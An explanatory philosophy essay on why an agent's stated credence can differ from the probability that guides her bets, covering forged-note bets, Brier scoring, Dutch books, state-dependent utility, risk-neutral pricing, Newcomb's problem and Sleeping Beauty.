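# When an agent's reported credences and its action-guiding probabilities should come apart

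## What are credences and action-guiding probabilities?

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident an agent is that a claim is true. An agent with credence 1 is certain of the claim, and one with credence 1/2 thinks it is as likely to be true as false. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have mostly expected this number to serve two purposes. The agent states it when someone asks how likely the claim is, and she relies on it when she decides what to do, such as whether to take a bet. Usually one number can serve both purposes, but in some cases it seems unable to.

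*When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, by Bradley and Leitgeb, describes a simple case in which the two differ. A bookmaker tosses a fair coin, hides the result and offers a gambler an even bet that it landed heads. The gambler knows that if the coin landed tails, the money on both sides is real, but if it landed heads, someone has swapped all the banknotes for forgeries that neither she nor the bookmaker can detect. She gets the same offer either way, and it looks the same, so it gives her no evidence about the coin and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Yet she should refuse the bet, because she would lose real money on tails and win only worthless paper on heads. At £10 a side, the bet is worth 1/2 × £0 + 1/2 × (−£10) = −£5 to her. Longer odds would not help, because more forged notes are still worth nothing, so she should bet as if heads were impossible even though she believes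 it is as likely as tails.

### Stating a probability

An agent's reported credence is the number she states when someone asks her how likely a claim is. It may differ from her actual credence, since she may round it, adjust it to please her audience, or lie. Scoring systems once gave weather forecasters another reason to misreport. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that these systems tempted forecasters into "hedging", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather.

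His remedy was a score that a forecaster cannot expect to improve by saying something she does not think. In its usual modern form, for an event that either happens or does not, the forecaster reports a probability r and takes a loss of (r − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If her credence is p, the loss she expects is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when r = p. With a credence of 0.7 she expects a loss of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, a loss of 0.25 if she reports 0.5 or 0.9, and a loss of 0.30 if she reports 1.

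A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true credence gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the event. Some natural-looking rules are not proper, such as one where the loss is the distance between the report r and the outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects to lose 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, so she does best by reporting 1.

Calibration concerns a forecaster's track record, whereas propriety concerns a single honest report. A forecaster is calibrated if, of the claims to which she gives probability p, a share p turn out true. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. The forecasters expected too much rain. It rained half the time when the forecast chance was 80 per cent or more, and 29 per cent of the time when it was between 40 and 59 per cent.

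However, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to distinguish between occasions. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated. On Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible, she would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

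### Acting on a probability

To choose using probabilities, an agent also needs utilities, which are numbers for how much she values each possible outcome. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the corresponding states of the world. The simple rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

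When the choice is only whether or not to act on a claim, the rule comes down to a threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is how much worse off the agent is for acting when the claim is false. Let M be the cost of a miss, which is how much worse off she is for not acting when the claim is true. If the claim has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and not acting has an expected cost of pM. She should act when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, and rearranging gives

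p > F / (F + M).

A fruit grower can cover her trees for £200, and would lose £2,000 of fruit if frost caught them uncovered. Covering them on a mild night wastes £200, while leaving them bare on a frosty night makes her £1,800 worse off than if she had paid for the covers. She should therefore cover them if her credence in frost is above 200 / (200 + 1,800) = 0.1. If her credence is 0.15, she should cover the trees, even though she can sincerely tell her neighbour that there will probably be no frost. She reports and acts on the same probability, 0.15, since the costs affect only the threshold.

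A bet is a choice of the same kind. Suppose a ticket costs £q and pays £1 if a claim is true. Buying it when the claim is false loses £q, and declining it when the claim is true forgoes £(1 − q), so the probability threshold for buying is q. The agent should buy at any price below her probability for the claim and sell at any price above it. The price at which she is indifferent is her fair price, which ordinarily equals her probability.

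The action-guiding probability of a claim is the number that gives the right choice when the agent puts it into this simple rule for a single bet taken at face value. Taking a bet at face value means making no separate allowance for forged notes or anything else unusual about her situation. For the gambler, the action-guiding probability of heads is 0, because that is the only number that leads her to turn down bets on heads at every price.

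### Why one number seemed enough

The match between fair price and probability suggested a way to measure belief. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at it independently in the later 1920s, as Gillies (2000) recounts in *The subjective theory*. Ramsey asked what it means to believe something to degree 2/3. He took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He argued that it could not be the strength of a feeling, because people's firmest beliefs often come with hardly any feeling. The established way to measure it was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person would accept. Ramsey saw betting as part of ordinary life, since anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

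Gillies sets up the bet so that the subject, Mr B, has no reason to cheat. Mr B names his price per unit of prize before Ms A, a psychologist, decides the size of the prize and whether he will buy or sell. He would name a low price if he knew he was buying and a high one if he knew he was selling. Since he doesn't know which he will do, he has to name the price he thinks fair. De Finetti asked his students and the porter to name such prices for Italian football matches, and the porter nearly always did best.

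If credences are prices, one can argue that they ought to obey the laws of probability. Under those laws, no probability is below 0, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. She will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. She will then have spent £1.20 and will get back £1 whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens.

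The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out two theorems. If an agent's betting prices break the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book against her, meaning a set of bets at those prices that guarantees her a loss. Conversely, if her prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book, as Kemeny and Lehman separately proved in 1955. The argument combines the first theorem with two premises, that an agent's credences match her betting prices and that it is irrational to be open to a sure loss. The conclusion is that her credences ought to obey the laws of probability.

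The Dutch book argument is not very persuasive as financial advice. The agent can decline to bet, and a foolish bookmaker might even buy both tickets from her, giving her a sure profit of 20p. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that even a real danger of losing money would be a practical failing, and that it takes a further step to show anything wrong with the beliefs themselves. But there is a different problem with using the argument to show that one number can both report a credence and guide action. The match between credences and betting prices is a premise of the argument, so the argument can't prove it.

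The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer an agent's probabilities and utilities together from her preferences among acts, without relying on prices in money. In his theory, as Titelbaum presents it in the chapter *Decision Theory*, expected utilities determine which acts a rational agent prefers. Savage showed that, conversely, if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One of these conditions is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.

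As a rough illustration, suppose we offer her a choice between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if a coin lands heads. If she picks rain, she must think rain is more probable than heads, however much she values the prize. Enough of these comparisons determine her probabilities, and her choices among gambles then determine her utilities. The method works only if the prize is worth the same to her in both events. For example, someone who saw the gambler refuse every bet on heads, but didn't know about the forged notes, would conclude that she gave heads a probability of 0.

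### Are credences betting odds?

Credences can be linked to betting by a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that a credence of 1/2 just is a disposition to treat even odds as fair. De Finetti is the usual example of someone who held it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads his *La prévision* (1937) as identifying degrees of belief with betting prices. The weak claim is that a credence of 1/2 makes it reasonable to accept even odds, other things being equal.

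Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, gives two good reasons to reject the strong claim that a belief must always bring the right betting preferences with it. First, if a being with beliefs but no preferences were more confident of P than of "P or Q", the flaw would surely be in her beliefs. Second, people use the Dutch book argument to criticise those whose beliefs do not fit together, so they already grant that someone can strongly believe P without believing "P or Q" as she should. That leaves them no ground for insisting that the right betting preferences must always follow. On Christensen's own view, a credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at 2 to 1. The credence justifies the odds, but a risk-averse agent may still be right to decline the bet.

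De Finetti may not have held the strong claim. Berkovitz argues in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti meant bets as a way to measure probabilities. De Finetti came to worry that people facing a bookmaker would have strategic reasons to misstate their probabilities, and in later work he replaced the bets with a variant of Brier's score, which needs no bookmaker. That worry makes sense only if people have probabilities before anyone offers them a bet. Ramsey also revised his view, dropping his earlier psychological account in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* and treating subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

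Bradley and Leitgeb need only the weak claim that an agent with credence 1/2 is "rationally permitted" to take an even bet, other things being equal. In the gambler's case other things are not equal, because what she stands to win or lose depends on how the coin fell. A defender of the strong claim would have to say either that the gambler does not really believe the coin is fair, which is hard to believe, or that a bet with forged notes is not a proper test of belief. The second reply is more sensible, but saying which tests are proper requires some idea of credence that does not itself come from the tests.

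### Two decision theories

Forged notes are a simple way to make the odds at which an agent should bet differ from her credence. We need a few more terms for harder cases, in which the agent is unsure who she is or what time it is, or the event depends on her own choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a self-locating belief as a belief "about one's position or situation in the world", as opposed to a belief about how the world is in itself. An agent could have a complete map of the world and still not know where she is on it. In the well-known Sleeping Beauty puzzle, Beauty lacks this kind of knowledge because she wakes without knowing what day it is.

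An ex ante plan is the policy with the highest expected value as judged by the agent before she has learned anything. It covers every situation she might later face. Once she is in one of those situations, an act other than the planned one may look best to her.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the best expected value. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that she should choose the act with the best expected value on the supposition that she performs it, even if the act is only a sign of the good outcome and not a cause of it. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich asks whether one should act only for the sake of what one might bring about, or whether a strong correlation between the act and something desirable is motive enough.

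The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick presented in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and a closed box, and may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he foresaw that she would take it alone, and nothing if he foresaw that she would take both. Under EDT she treats her choice as evidence of what he predicted. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one. Under CDT she reasons that her choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Taking both gets her $1,000 more whatever the probability that the million is there, so she takes both.

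The two reasoners can agree on every probability, including how likely the million is given each choice. They disagree about which probabilities should weight the prizes. EDT uses conditional probabilities and CDT uses causal ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. If an agent could settle her policy ex ante, before the predictor studied her, and he would detect it, then even by CDT's standard she should settle on taking one box, although CDT favours taking both once the money is in place.

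Philosophers still disagree about whether causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) is correct. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that Newcomb cases support CDT, that Arif Ahmed's examples support EDT, and that we need a new theory to get all of these cases right.

### What "come apart" means

An agent's credence and her action-guiding probability should differ when she is right to hold one number as her credence and also right to choose as if the probability were another. If she has misjudged the evidence or bets carelessly, the two numbers may well differ, but only by mistake. Lying makes her reported credence differ from her actual credence; an honest agent reports the credence she has. The fruit grower covers her trees against a frost she does not expect, but her credence and her action-guiding probability are the same.

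One can speak of action-guiding probabilities without taking a view on whether they or credences are more basic. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, suggests that in some cases of self-locating uncertainty betting odds, not credences, guide rational action, and he asks which of them decision theory should be built on. But an agent can also keep her credence and calculate the expected value in full. The gambler who enters 1/2 for heads and £0 for the forged winnings gets an expected value of −£5 and declines the bet without using a second probability. On this view, the probability of 0 on which she seems to act is shorthand for her credence of 1/2 together with what she knows about the banknotes.

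## Why can fair betting odds differ from belief in ordinary cases?

An agent's fair price for a bet on a claim can differ from her credence in it even if she has a perfect memory and there is only one of her. This can happen just because money is worth more to her if the claim is true than if it is false, or the other way round.

### Weighting the stakes

Suppose an agent has credence p in a claim E, and someone offers her a ticket that costs £q and pays £1 if E is true. Let w₁ be how much a pound is worth to her if E is true, and w₀ how much it is worth if E is false. Buying the ticket gains her £(1 − q) or loses her £q, so her expected gain is

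p(1 − q)w₁ − (1 − p)qw₀.

The fair price is the one that makes this zero, so

q = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀).

If w₁ = w₀, the weights cancel and her fair price equals her credence. Otherwise the two differ, unless she is already certain about E. It is easiest to see by how much if we write the formula in terms of odds:

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × (w₁ / w₀).

An agent's fair betting odds on E are the odds that match her credence in E, multiplied by the value of a pound to her if E is true divided by its value to her if E is false.

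For the gambler who might be playing with forged banknotes, w₁ is 0 for a bet on heads, so her fair price is 0 even though her credence in heads is 1/2. For a bet on tails the weights are reversed, and her fair price is the full £1. She should be willing to pay 99p for a ticket on tails, since she gains a real penny if she is right and loses only forged money if she is wrong. Her prices of 0 and 1 obey the laws of probability, so there is no Dutch book against her, but neither price matches her credence.

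Fair betting odds can differ from credence even when the money is genuine in both cases. Suppose a sealed card sets the prize at £10 if the coin landed heads and £20 if it landed tails, and the ticket costs a fixed fraction of the prize. For a bet on heads, w₁ is 1 and w₀ is 2, so the fair price for a gambler with a credence of 1/2 is 1/3 of the prize. At that price she gains £6.67 on heads and loses £6.67 on tails. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, make the general point that if the price and the prize are both twice as large when the bettor loses, she needs better odds for the bet to be fair.

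The card has to be sealed, because if she saw that the prize was £20 she would know that the coin had landed tails. Bradley and Leitgeb set aside a simpler version of their forgery example, in which nobody offers a bet if the coin lands heads, for the same reason. The gambler should refuse any bet on heads in that version, but the offer also shows her that the coin landed tails, so her credence and her fair price fall together. With forged notes, or in their related case where she hallucinates some of the offers, she learns nothing from the offer and only the price falls. They conclude that a credence justifies the matching odds only if the size or existence of the bet does not depend on the event in a way that is hidden from the agent.

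### Insurance

An insurance policy is a bet that pays out if the policyholder suffers a loss, and here nothing needs to be hidden. Suppose a householder has a credence of 0.1 that a fire will destroy much of what she owns, and an extra pound would be worth twice as much to her after a fire as without one. Her fair price for £1 of cover is

0.1 × 2 / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.2 / 1.1 ≈ 0.18.

An insurer with thousands of policies values a pound about equally whether or not a householder's home burns down. If the chance of fire is 10%, each pound of cover costs the insurer about 10p on average, plus expenses. At a premium of 15p, the householder and the insurer can both expect to benefit, even though they agree about the risk of fire.

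The price of 18p is for the first pound of cover. As she buys more, she would lose less in a fire, so w₁/w₀ falls. If a fire would hurt her only financially, then once she has full cover, a pound is worth the same to her whether or not there is a fire, and she should pay only 10p for another pound of cover.

The same reasoning applies to any bet that offsets a risk the bettor already bears. The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit" because people pay for being wrong. The economics blogger Noah Smith objected, in a post excerpted in *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, that a bet's risk depends mainly on how it relates to the bettor's other assets. An ice-cream seller who bets on a wet summer may expect a dry one and want some income if she is wrong.

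### Why choices do not reveal credences

The householder values money more after a fire because she would be poorer. An event can also change the value of a prize directly. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, and a holiday is worth less to someone too ill to enjoy it. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which the agent receives it.

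State-dependent utility makes it hard to infer credences from choices. If the householder will pay up to 18p for £1 of cover, then p·w₁ and (1 − p)·w₀ are in the ratio 2 to 9. That ratio fits a credence of 0.1 if a pound is worth twice as much to her after a fire, 0.18 if it is worth the same either way, and 0.31 if it is worth half as much after a fire. Observing more of her bets on the fire would not help, because they all depend on the same two products of probability and value.

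Savage's method has the same difficulty. It assumes that each prize is worth the same to the agent in every state, but we cannot confirm this from her preferences. If we double the utility of every prize in one state, halve the probability of that state, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, her ranking of acts stays the same. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, describes two neglected dimensions along which infinitely many representations fit the same preferences: state-dependence and the less well-known act-dependence.

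In *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (1990), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane used state-dependent utility to argue that the Dutch book argument can test whether someone's betting odds are consistent without measuring her beliefs. Suppose a trader has a credence of 1/2 that the government will devalue the pound tomorrow. A pound will be worth $1 if it does and $2 if it does not, and a dollar is worth the same to her either way. Her fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on devaluation is 50 cents, or half the prize. If the ticket is priced in pounds and pays £1 instead, her fair price is a third of the prize, because a pound is worth half as much to her if she wins as if she loses. At today's exchange rate of $1.50, a third of a pound is also worth 50 cents, so nobody can exploit her by trading one ticket against the other. An observer could read her credence as 1/2 or 1/3,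 depending on which currency he assumed had a constant value for her.

Economists have suggested ways to separate the two factors. Jacques Drèze's approach relies on events that the agent can influence. For example, how much the householder will pay for fire prevention depends on how much worse off a fire would leave her. Suppose we compensate her until she no longer minds whether there is a fire. We then promise her another £1 if there is a fire, and find that to make her indifferent again we must also promise her £2 if there is no fire. A pound must then be worth twice as much to her if there is a fire as if there isn't, so her fair price of 18p implies a credence of 0.1.

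Edi Karni and his colleagues turned to hypothetical choices. We could ask the householder what she would pay for £1 of cover if the chance of a fire were 1/2. If she says 67p, a pound is again worth twice as much to her after a fire. But this method relies on what she says she would do, and betting was attractive because it seemed to replace such statements with observable behaviour. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, also finds that a full solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), he disputes the prevailing view that the problem can be solved only if the agent can influence the event.

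### Two probabilities in finance

Traders and risk managers routinely use two probabilities for the same event. Suppose a share costs £100 today and will be worth either £120 or £90 in a year, and ignore interest. The risk-neutral probability of a rise is the number that makes the average future value equal to today's price:

120q + 90(1 − q) = 100, so q = 1/3.

A trader can use this number to price an option to buy the share for £100 in a year. The option will be worth £20 if the share rises and nothing if it falls, so its price should be £20 × 1/3, or £6.67. She can check this by borrowing £60, adding £6.67 of her own and buying two-thirds of a share. If the share rises, her holding is worth £80, which leaves £20 after she repays the loan. If the share falls, her holding is worth £60, just enough to repay it. Since her £6.67 buys the same payoffs as the option, the option should cost the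 same, whatever anyone believes about the chance of a rise.

Investors may well believe that the chance of a rise is 1/2. They then expect the share to be worth £105 on average, and the extra £5 is their reward for bearing the risk. By the stake-weighting formula, a credence of 1/2 and a fair price of 1/3 mean a pound is worth half as much to them after a rise as after a fall. That makes sense if the share tends to rise when they are already doing well. A bank's risk manager who wants to know how often such shares fall should use 1/2. A trader who used 1/2 to price the option would pay up to £10 for it. Anyone could then sell it to her for £10, spend £6.67 on matching its payoffs and keep £3.33 for certain.

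The risk-neutral probability is action-guiding because it gives the right price when the trader treats every pound as equally valuable. She can use it without believing that the share has only a one-in-three chance of rising.

### When the bet interferes

In all these cases, offering or making the bet does not affect the event or the agent's evidence about it. But Ramsey warned that proposing a bet could change a person's opinion, just as introducing an electric charge to measure a field can disturb the field. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) argues that such interference is a fundamental problem for anyone who equates credences with betting odds.

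The offer of a bet may itself be evidence about the outcome. Suppose a racegoer has a credence of 1/2 that a horse will win, and a bookmaker offers to sell her a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if it does. She suspects that he has inside information, and thinks he is three times as likely to make this offer if the horse is going to lose. The offer should lower her credence to 1/4. If he had offered to buy a ticket from her instead, similar reasoning might have raised it to 3/4. She would then buy only below 25p and sell only above 75p, so there would be no price at which she would do both.

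Bradley and Leitgeb deny that such an offer makes the racegoer's betting odds differ from her credence, because her new credence matches the price she will now pay. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the bet was supposed to reveal the credence she had before the offer. Bradley and Leitgeb are right about her decision, since she acts on the credence she would now report. But the reply is a good objection to using bets to measure credences, because the offer changed the credence that the bet was supposed to measure.

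Rabinowicz and Eriksson also describe a bad offer that leaves her credence unchanged. A bookmaker proposes a bet at 50p but will tell her whether she is buying or selling only after she agrees. She has no idea which result his information favours, so her credence stays at 1/2. But if he knows the result, he will sell her the ticket when the horse is going to lose and buy it from her when the horse is going to win, and she will lose 50p either way. The method of measuring Mr B's beliefs, in which Ms A chooses who buys after he names his price, has the same weakness. Mr B should name his true credence only if he is confident that Ms A knows no more than he does.

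Sometimes the event affects whether the bet goes ahead. In an example from Bovens and Rabinowicz, someone with a credence of 1/2 that it will snow at noon tomorrow wants a friend to drive into town in the morning and place a bet for her. Snow is likely to follow a cold night, and after a cold night the friend's car may not start. Suppose the friend has a 1/4 chance of reaching the bookmaker if it is going to snow and a 3/4 chance if it is not. These chances act as w₁ and w₀, because they determine how much of the bet she can expect to have in each case. Her fair price is

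(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4) = 1/4.

By Bayes' theorem, this is also her credence that it will snow, given that her friend places the bet. If a neighbour asks her about the weather, she should say the chance of snow is 1/2, but she should tell her friend not to pay more than 25p for a £1 ticket. The same calculation works for the forged notes, where the probability of heads is 0 given that the gambler is betting with real money.

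A bet can also affect the event itself. *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2011) discusses a smoker who thinks she is unlikely to quit but would find it easier if she had bet a lot of money on it. Suppose her credence that she will quit is 0.2, but would be 0.6 if she made the bet. Even ignoring how much she wants to quit, she should pay up to 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if she quits. Other bets make the event less likely. Someone who is confident of falling asleep tonight might lie awake if she bet on it, and Rees imagines a snooker player who might miss an important shot because he has bet £1,000 on it.

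Rabinowicz and Eriksson give a rule that covers both kinds of interference. The most an agent should pay per pound of prize is, roughly,

P(E would be true if she made the bet | she has the opportunity to bet).

If making the bet would not affect E, this is just her credence in E given the opportunity to bet. If the opportunity is not evidence about E either, it is her ordinary credence in E. In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) conclude that the more complicated credence is the one that guides rational betting.

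The smoker may not have a single fair price. A £1 bet would hardly strengthen her resolve, so the price she should pay per pound depends on how much she bets. Selling a ticket on her quitting would give her a reason to go on smoking. Suppose this would lower her chance of quitting to 0.05. She should then be willing to sell for anything above 5p and buy for anything below 60p, so she should accept either side of the bet at 30p.

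Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) can give different prices for a bet when accepting it is evidence about the claim but does not affect whether the claim is true. In one of Rabinowicz and Eriksson's examples, a woman who is fairly sure that she is not a gambler is offered a bet that she is not. Accepting would be evidence that she is one. Suppose her credence that she is not a gambler is 0.9, but would be 0.6 if she accepted. Under EDT she should pay at most 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if she is not a gambler. Under CDT she can pay up to 90p, since one bet will not turn her into a gambler. However, she may notice before deciding that she is tempted, and she should take that evidence into account even under CDT, because she already has it when she acts.

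A bet on a likely claim can be worthless, either because placing the bet makes the claim false or because the winnings would be useless. Rees reports several examples from Eriksson and Rabinowicz. Someone may be fairly confident that she will make no bets in the next five minutes, but she is certain to lose if she bets on it now. If she bets that the world will end this year, she may well win but won't be able to collect. The formula then gives a fair price of 0, however likely she thinks the world is to end, because w₁ is 0. Even so, the bookmaker William Hill reportedly took £119 in bets, at odds of 1,000,000 to 1, that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would end the world.

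### Were the stakes just misdescribed?

A natural reply is that credences and betting odds do not differ in these cases, because the bets' real stakes were not the apparent ones. An agent who describes her stakes correctly can keep her credence and still choose well, as the gambler did when she counted her forged winnings as £0.

This works for forged notes, insurance, devaluation and the end of the world, and for the snow bet if the bettor includes the possibility that her friend never gets to the bookmaker. The householder will make the same choices whether she uses 0.18 and treats all pounds alike, or uses 0.1 and counts a pound as worth twice as much after a fire. She should report 0.1, because only that number is her credence.

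The smoker's case needs a different correction. She may have described the money correctly, but she needs to use her credence that she would quit if she made the bet, rather than her credence that she will quit. A single credence function can contain both, so she can consistently report 0.2 for one and 0.6 for the other. When the bookmaker reveals his information by offering a bet, the racegoer only needs to update her credence before she decides.

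The reply is less helpful to someone who wants to define credences as betting odds. To describe the stakes correctly, we must know what money is worth to the agent in each state, and we cannot learn this from her bets alone. Some defenders of betting odds claim only that the odds measure credences, as a thermometer measures temperature within a certain range. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that there is no comparable range of propositions for which the odds are reliable, since an offer to bet could in principle be evidence about any proposition.

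Another defence treats a credence as a disposition to bet that disappears when someone offers a bet. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish, like that of a wire that is disposed to conduct electricity but has a circuit-breaker that would cut the current as soon as a conductor touched it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this idea attractive but doubt that it works if offering a bet normally removes the disposition, rather than only occasionally. The defence would also defeat the purpose of using bets, which was to make credences observable.

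It is harder to say whether the stakes are misdescribed when an agent may make the same bet more than once. Sleeping Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and each time someone offers her a bet on heads. Bradley and Leitgeb compare her situation to the forgery case, because she makes an extra bet only when she will lose it. Bovens and Rabinowicz reject the comparison, since every bet she is offered is real. She would have to decide whether the stakes of a choice she makes on Monday include the money she may lose on Tuesday.

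## What do Sleeping Beauty's bets and accuracy scores show about her credence?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is about what an agent should believe when she may face the same question twice without remembering the first time. Researchers explain the experiment to Beauty on Sunday and put her to sleep. They wake her briefly on Monday, send her back to sleep and then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they let her sleep until the experiment ends on Wednesday. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. What should her credence be that the coin lands heads?

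Adam Elga, who brought the problem to philosophers' attention in 2000, answered 1/3. David Lewis replied a year later that the answer was 1/2. Philosophers call those who answer 1/3 thirders and those who answer 1/2 halfers.

The argument for 1/2 is that Beauty has learned nothing about the coin. Her credence in heads on Sunday should be 1/2, because the coin is fair. She knew then that she would wake at least once without knowing the day, so waking gives her no reason to change her credence. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, credits Frank Arntzenius with noticing that the argument also needs the premise that Beauty has lost no relevant information since Sunday.

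Elga's argument for 1/3 starts from the three situations Beauty might be in: Monday with heads, Monday with tails, and Tuesday with tails. The two tails wakings seem the same to her and belong to the same course of events, so she should find them equally likely. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and they have not tossed it yet. So before they told her the day, she should have thought Monday with heads as likely as Monday with tails. All three situations are therefore equally likely, and since heads is true in only one of them, her credence in heads on waking should be 1/3.

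Halfers disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be once she knows that it is Monday. Lewis held that she should rule out Tuesday and rescale her other credences, which raises her credence in heads to 2/3. "Double halfers" hold that it should stay at 1/2.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
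| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

All three positions have awkward consequences. The thirder changes her credence in heads when she wakes, even though she knew she would wake. Lewis's Beauty is twice as confident of heads as of tails for a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet. The double halfer has to give up the standard rule for updating credences. Yamada's *Laying Sleeping Beauty to Rest* reports that most of those who have taken a side agree with Elga.

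### A bet at every waking

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock tried to settle what Beauty's credence should be with a Dutch book. His bookmaker must not know anything that Beauty doesn't, so the researchers put him to sleep, wake him and drug him on the same schedule as her. On waking, he can't tell whether he has already offered her a bet, so he must offer the same bet each time.

Suppose Beauty is a halfer and accepts even odds on the coin whenever someone offers them. On Sunday the bookmaker bets her £15 at even odds, with Beauty backing tails. At each waking he bets her £10 at even odds, with Beauty backing heads. Bradley and Leitgeb set out the results in a table like this one:

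| | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | no bet | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£10 | −£10 | −£5 |

She loses £5 either way, although each bet looked fair to her. The bookmaker could add a few pence to her winnings so that every bet looked better than fair, and she would still lose nearly £5.

If Beauty's credence in heads drops to 1/3 when she wakes, she will want to win £20 for every £10 she risks on heads. Suppose she bets £15 on tails at even odds on Sunday, then risks £10 on heads at each waking. With those odds she gains £5 overall if the coin lands heads and loses £5 if it lands tails, so there is no Dutch book. Changing the stakes won't help the bookmaker. If she bets £y on Sunday and risks £x at each waking to win £2x, her result is 2x − y on heads and y − 2x on tails. One is the negative of the other, so she cannot lose both ways.

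Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders, but Briggs argues that it works only if the bookmaker deceives Beauty. On Sunday she takes a bet that wins £15 on heads and loses £15 on tails. On Monday she takes one that loses £20 on heads and wins £10 on tails, which is fair for someone with a credence of 1/3 in heads. Together these bets lose her £5 however the coin lands. But if she knows that the bookmaker comes only on Monday, she learns the day when he arrives. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2, and she refuses the bet. If he also comes on Tuesday, she wins another £10 on tails and finishes £5 ahead in that case. A set of bets counts against an agent's credences only if she would accept the bets knowing how the bookmaker will behave.

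Hitchcock's bookmaker passes this test. But his Dutch book assumes that Beauty values each bet by what that bet alone wins or loses, and whether she should depends on whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory.

### Bets that exist only when they lose

Bradley and Leitgeb accept that Beauty must bet as if her credence in heads were 1/3, but they deny that her bets are evidence of her credence. At even odds, a bet on heads is fair on Monday, when it is offered however the coin lands, but it is a certain loss on Tuesday, when it is offered only if the coin landed tails. Beauty doesn't know which day it is, so she should refuse a bet that could be either fair or a certain loss. If she refuses the waking bets, Hitchcock's Dutch book cannot be made against her.

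To show that the price and the credence can differ in this way, they describe a case they call Hallucination. Someone tosses a fair coin and the agent goes through two stages, each with what seems to be an offer of an even bet on heads. If the coin landed tails, both offers are real. If it landed heads, one is real and she hallucinates the other, and she cannot tell which. Her experiences are the same in either case, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. When she considers an offer, there are four possibilities, each with a probability of 1/4:

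- The coin landed tails and this is the first bet, which is real.
- The coin landed tails and this is the second bet, which is real.
- The coin landed heads and this bet is real.
- The coin landed heads and she is hallucinating.

With £10 at stake, accepting is worth

1/4 × (−£10) + 1/4 × (−£10) + 1/4 × £10 + 1/4 × £0 = −£2.50.

The bet is fair only if she stands to win £20 for each £10 she risks. Her fair price for a bet on heads is therefore 1/3 of the prize, the same as Beauty's, even though her credence in heads is 1/2. The stake-weighting formula gives the same price, because only half of her bets are real if the coin lands heads.

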